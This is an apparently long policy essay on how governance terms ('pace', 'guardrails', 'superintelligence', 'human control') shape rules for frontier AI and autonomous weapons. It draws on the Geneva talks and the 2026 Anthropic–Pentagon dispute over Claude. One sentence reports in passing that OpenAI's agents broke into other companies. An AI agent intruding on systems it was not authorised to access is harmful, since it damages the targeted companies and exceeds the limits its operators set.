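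The two November statements are consistent if guardrails are measures that companies install themselves. The White House had produced an example on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

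Like "human control" in Geneva, "guardrails" can describe opposite policies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) uses the word for UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals, which include independent oversight and holding companies to account. Trump and Guterres could both favour guardrails while disagreeing about whether any government should enforce them.

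The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and asked Congress to put the new term into law. Less than a week earlier, Sanders and Casar had proposed to ban "artificial superintelligence". The order does not affect their bill, which has its own definition, but it does make the campaign's term less precise. Campaigners had used the word for a future machine that they said nobody should build yet, and federal agencies will now use it for the software they already have. A voter who hears of a "superintelligence ban" may reasonably wonder whether it covers chatbots.

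### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction statement feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from problems such as biased software and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) in three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them.

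The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more in every case. So at least among the public, the two kinds of concern do not seem to compete.

The result applies less directly to governments, because a parliament has to decide which bill to debate first, while a survey respondent can be very worried about five risks at once. Helfrich's complaint about "frontier AI" concerned policymakers, whom these experiments did not study. A few headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

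Hoes and Gilardi also varied the whole story about AI, including the kind of harm described, so their experiments tested messages rather than names and cannot show whether "pace" wins more support than "pause". To test that, a researcher would describe one rule, such as a 90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next, and call it a "pause", a "pacing rule", a "guardrail" or a "regulation" at random for different respondents. Republicans' answers would be especially interesting, since Trump has accepted one of these words and rejected another. The researcher should also ask respondents how long they think the rule would last and whether they think companies would have to obey it. If "pace" gained support only because people assumed it was voluntary, the gain would disappear once someone drafted a binding law.

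Ordinary polls cannot replace such a test. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that the Future of Life Institute published with its superintelligence statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. Sanders's bill would satisfy only the first group, because its ban has no end date.

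### Many signatures, few obligations

Campaign terms have gained support much faster than governments have created legal duties. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in Washington eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, even though the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for limits. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The binding American rules on frontier models are state laws, and California passed its law in 2025, before anyone campaigned under the name "pacing".

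The milder word may still have drawn more cooperation from companies than the stronger ones did. No leading company accepted the 2023 pause, but six companies signed the September accord within three weeks of Amodei's essay, and at least Anthropic admitted outside evaluators. The name explains only part of this difference, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies that summer and legislators were under pressure before an election. Berkowitz suggests that the industry may have endorsed a slowdown to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

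Guterres tried to move the subject to the UN. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks.

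In the same speech, Guterres repeated his call to start negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Three days earlier, the CCW's parties had dropped the word "negotiate" from their mandate. For AI in general, he asked only for a "framework". That word is as vague here as it was in the CCW, so governments can welcome a framework without accepting binding rules.

The first replies did not settle that argument. The Barbados summit's Call to Action mainly urges investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A week later Hassabis backed Burnham's proposed pact, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". But company leaders cannot make international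 law, and Trump had rejected robust regulation four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados.

The red lines call urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Guterres's timetable gives governments until November 2027 to produce a framework, which might not contain any red lines.

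## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Some proposals for international agreements on frontier AI are modelled on nuclear or environmental treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites treaties on ozone, climate and missile defence. The Geneva weapons talks are a less encouraging model, but they left a long record of how governments reacted to particular words.

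*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that treats military AI and advanced civilian AI together. Chesterman blames the slow progress in the CCW particularly on disputes over the meaning of LAWS and "meaningful human control". He adds that governments better able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The lessons tested here are inferred from the Geneva record, although Maas's work supports parts of several.

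### Limits of the comparison

In Geneva, delegations represent the armies that would own the weapons, but with frontier AI, a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman thinks Maas's book gives this too little attention. He points to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which UN members committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Governments still have leverage, such as American export controls on advanced chips, but a term for frontier AI has to influence companies as well as diplomats.

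The CCW decides by consensus, but a legislature can outvote its minority, so supporters of a national AI law have less need for vague wording. Courts would also have to interpret any vague wording, and in many countries they read undefined legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, as Maas notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions. A judge may therefore understand "frontier AI" differently from an engineer.

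Lawmakers can also count the operations used to train a model, while nobody has a unit for autonomy. But a numerical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Maas calls this "governance misspecification", which happens when a legal term stands in for a danger but no longer matches it.

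Frontier AI is harder to prohibit than autonomous weapons because it has more civilian uses. Loitering munitions have little use outside the armed forces, but a hospital and a military planner may use the same frontier model. Frontier AI also changes faster. Chesterman recalls the hurried efforts to fit generative AI into the EU's AI Act when the Act was already in draft. Both he and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma: rules are easiest to introduce early, when regulators know least about a technology, and become harder to introduce once its effects are clear.

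### Name a capability rather than a category

The GGE reached consensus in September 2026 on a description of what a weapon is "capable of" doing, after years of disagreement about which weapons belonged in the category. According to Chesterman, Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because they have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond to an identifiable harm. Like the GGE, he would focus on capabilities.

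In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for removing the term "AI" from policy debates as far as possible. They survey its military uses, from software that searches the Pentagon's rulebooks to swarms of drones, and find different problems in each. For example, a language model that summarises rules might change a key legal term, while an officer using a system that recommends targets might be tempted to let it decide who dies.

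Wood and colleagues also distinguish "last mile" from "full mission" autonomy in weapons. With "last mile" autonomy, a missile completes an attack within narrow limits that people have set, or after jamming has cut its link to the operator. The main worry is whether it works reliably. With "full mission" autonomy, a machine receives a broad goal and devises its own plan, and commanders may struggle to supervise several such machines at once. The researchers warn that treating such different systems as one subject could produce rules that are "unworkable or downright foolish".

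This advice is hard to apply to frontier models because one model can do many of the tasks that Wood and colleagues want to keep apart. A developer may not know before training what a model will be able to do, whereas the designers of a munition usually know whether it can choose its own target. Yet the developer needs to know beforehand whether a law will apply. Maas includes this kind of clarity among the proposed criteria for a good definition, but warns that tests of AI abilities also have flaws.

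The lesson carries over if lawmakers decide separately which developers have to test their models and what those developers must do after testing. A compute threshold can settle the first question, and the capabilities found in testing can settle the second. For example, a law could require stronger security for any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. People could then argue about evidence of a specific danger, which is hard to do when the legal term is "frontier" or "superintelligence".

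### Expect an alarming name to open talks, not to settle them

The term "killer robots" probably helped a well-connected coalition get attention, but many more governments at the talks supported human control than supported a ban. *AI is Like…*, Maas's 2023 review of 55 analogies for AI, cites research suggesting that vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

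He also cites a 2011 study of metaphors for crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus", who put more emphasis on public-health measures. But a majority of both groups favored law enforcement.

The "extinction" statement of 2023 had a similarly limited effect, since company heads could sign it without agreeing to a "pause". Maas adds that a term can delay regulation if people consider it speculative, even when they are wrong. Critics of the term "killer robots" made the same complaint about the Terminator. Maas does see a democratic benefit in futuristic terms. Some leading laboratories openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, and if policymakers use that term, the public can debate whether it wants the laboratories to succeed.

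One objection is that frontier AI never needed an alarming name to get attention. Chesterman dates serious work on governing advanced models to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. He also argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as when the United Nations was founded after the Second World War. Autonomous weapons had neither a popular product nor, at first, any victims, so attention to them depended more on their name.

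So only the second half of this lesson carries over well. Campaigners whose subject is already in the news gain little from a more frightening word, and need a specific rule that governments could adopt.

### Fix the content of a vague standard early

In 2014, delegates could discuss "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was, but in their last week of drafting in 2026 they still disagreed about whether the measures for achieving control were optional. Maas explains that vagueness helps at the start because a broad term such as "ethical AI" can let people pursue a shared programme while disagreeing about its ultimate purpose. Legal scholars call this an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term "pace" arguably did the same for the heads of rival AI companies.

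Fixing details early risks getting them wrong. In the late 1960s, the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they prohibited placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas cites this as another example of governance misspecification. A ban on such weapons "in space" would have closed the gap, but it might also have covered ordinary long-range missiles, which pass through space on their way to a target.

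Detailed rules written early are therefore safest when somebody has the authority to correct them. Correction is difficult in a treaty body where any party can object, but a legislature can let a regulator revise a testing method every year. Legislators also have more reason to define their terms early than the negotiators in Geneva did. If they leave a phrase such as California's "meaningful human oversight" undefined, a court may settle its meaning only after an accident, when it is too late for the company to change its practice.

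### Leave the legal form open only with a deadline

The open-ended word "instrument" kept Russia and the United States in the process in 2023 and again in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its Group of Governmental Experts two years to finish. António Guterres has proposed a similarly open-ended "framework" for AI, with a deadline of one year.

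A deadline alone puts little pressure on a government that benefits from delay. The red lines campaign asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and in early December none existed. In the CCW, a single party can still block a protocol in 2028. The Geneva record so far shows that leaving the legal form open can attract reluctant governments, but not that a deadline makes them choose one.

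Chesterman objects more broadly that non-binding commitments are not necessarily bad. Human rights norms grew in the twentieth century partly because governments deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many countries could accept. But those norms took decades to develop, and Chesterman doubts there is that much time with AI.

The lesson is weak unless missing the date has a consequence. A legislature could make voluntary testing compulsory from a set date unless it votes otherwise. Governments that want a treaty could agree in advance to draft one elsewhere if a consensus body fails. Chesterman describes an American scheme whose future is less certain. By the time he wrote, the Trump administration had provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking process was classified. Outsiders would find it hard to judge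 whether such a scheme was becoming stricter.

### Judge a friendly name by the duties behind it

In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a text on "responsible" military AI that required little of them, and neither endorsed its successor in 2026. The AI summits also broadened their subject. Chesterman reports that many attendees described the "AI Action" summit in Paris as closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI.

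Anyone can check whether such a text requires its signers to do anything they were not already doing. In the Paris Call of November 2026, the promise to publish evaluation findings in a standard format might change a company's behaviour, but the promise to support outside testing "where appropriate" might not.

The strongest objection to this test is that it may lead people to dismiss a useful first step. California, for example, later wrote into law the kind of safety framework that leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. The test is therefore worth repeating after a year or two to see whether the duties have grown. With that addition, the lesson carries over almost unchanged, because it works equally well for a treaty, a state law and a company pledge.

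Agreeing to a friendly phrase can also mean giving up more than it seems to. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this "a simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). For Anthropic, agreeing meant losing its power to refuse particular uses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

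The dispute began with contracts for Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which American forces were using for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

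The Trump administration calls the US defense department the Department of War, but Wood and colleagues say they will keep writing "Department of Defense" until Congress changes the name by statute.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But Amodei objected that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails did not exist.

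Parnell said that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Philadelphia Inquirer left out the condition about human involvement and reported that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. That would have been a much broader promise, and hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive, which regulates such weapons without banning them.

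Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous". The table shows the result of applying the public statements to four possible uses of Claude. The answers are inferences, and they might be different under the draft contracts.

| Possible use of Claude | Did Anthropic exclude it? | Did the Pentagon say it did not want it? | Would "all lawful purposes" allow it? |
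|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending targets to an officer who approves each strike | No | No | If lawful |
| Guiding a munition to a tank its operator chose, after jamming cuts the link | Probably not | No | If lawful |
| Searching a valley for any tank and attacking it | Unclear | Probably not, because a person launched the weapon | If lawful |
| Receiving a broad goal, then planning and carrying out strikes | Yes | Probably | If lawful |

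The valley search shows a real problem of wording. Claude would select and engage the tank, but a commander would have chosen the valley, so it is unclear whether people are out of the loop "entirely". Under the Pentagon's directive, this would be an autonomous weapon, yet a spokesman could truthfully say that it involved a human. The two sides could have solved this with a better definition.

A definition would not have solved the last case, in which a machine plans and carries out its own strikes, because the main disagreement was about who decides which uses are allowed. Both sides suggested that they did not want this use, but the Pentagon still would not accept Anthropic's exclusion of it. Deseret News (2026) reports Amodei's view that both uses Anthropic excluded were technically legal. Accepting "all lawful purposes" would therefore have left the decision to the government. The talks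 also failed over domestic surveillance, where the meaning of "autonomous" was irrelevant.

The wording still mattered because it could settle that question. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If that description is fair, the Pentagon was willing to put the limits in writing as long as it could set them aside. The phrase "where appropriate" gives signers of the Paris Call a similar freedom.

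The Pentagon had a serious argument, because an elected government, unlike a supplier, has to answer for military decisions. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes those decisions. But a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a task it thinks the product cannot do safely. The two sides would then have to agree on who judges whether a model is reliable enough. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

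Anthropic's position was also narrower than that of the campaign against "killer robots". Campaigners who argue from human dignity would reject a machine that kills people on its own no matter how accurate it became, but Amodei's objection could disappear with a better model and proper safeguards. A headline saying that Anthropic opposes killer robots would obscure this difference.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In August federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case and called the government's conduct retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's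 conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk.

Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The judges have to decide how far the government may go against a supplier that insists on its own conditions, and no definition of "autonomous" would settle that question.

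Chesterman sees the dispute as a sign that the separate debates about military AI and advanced AI may merge. If they do, rules that require "human control" will have to specify whose judgement prevails when a developer and a government customer disagree. The GGE's drafts place the duty of control on states, so the delegations in Geneva have not had to settle that question.
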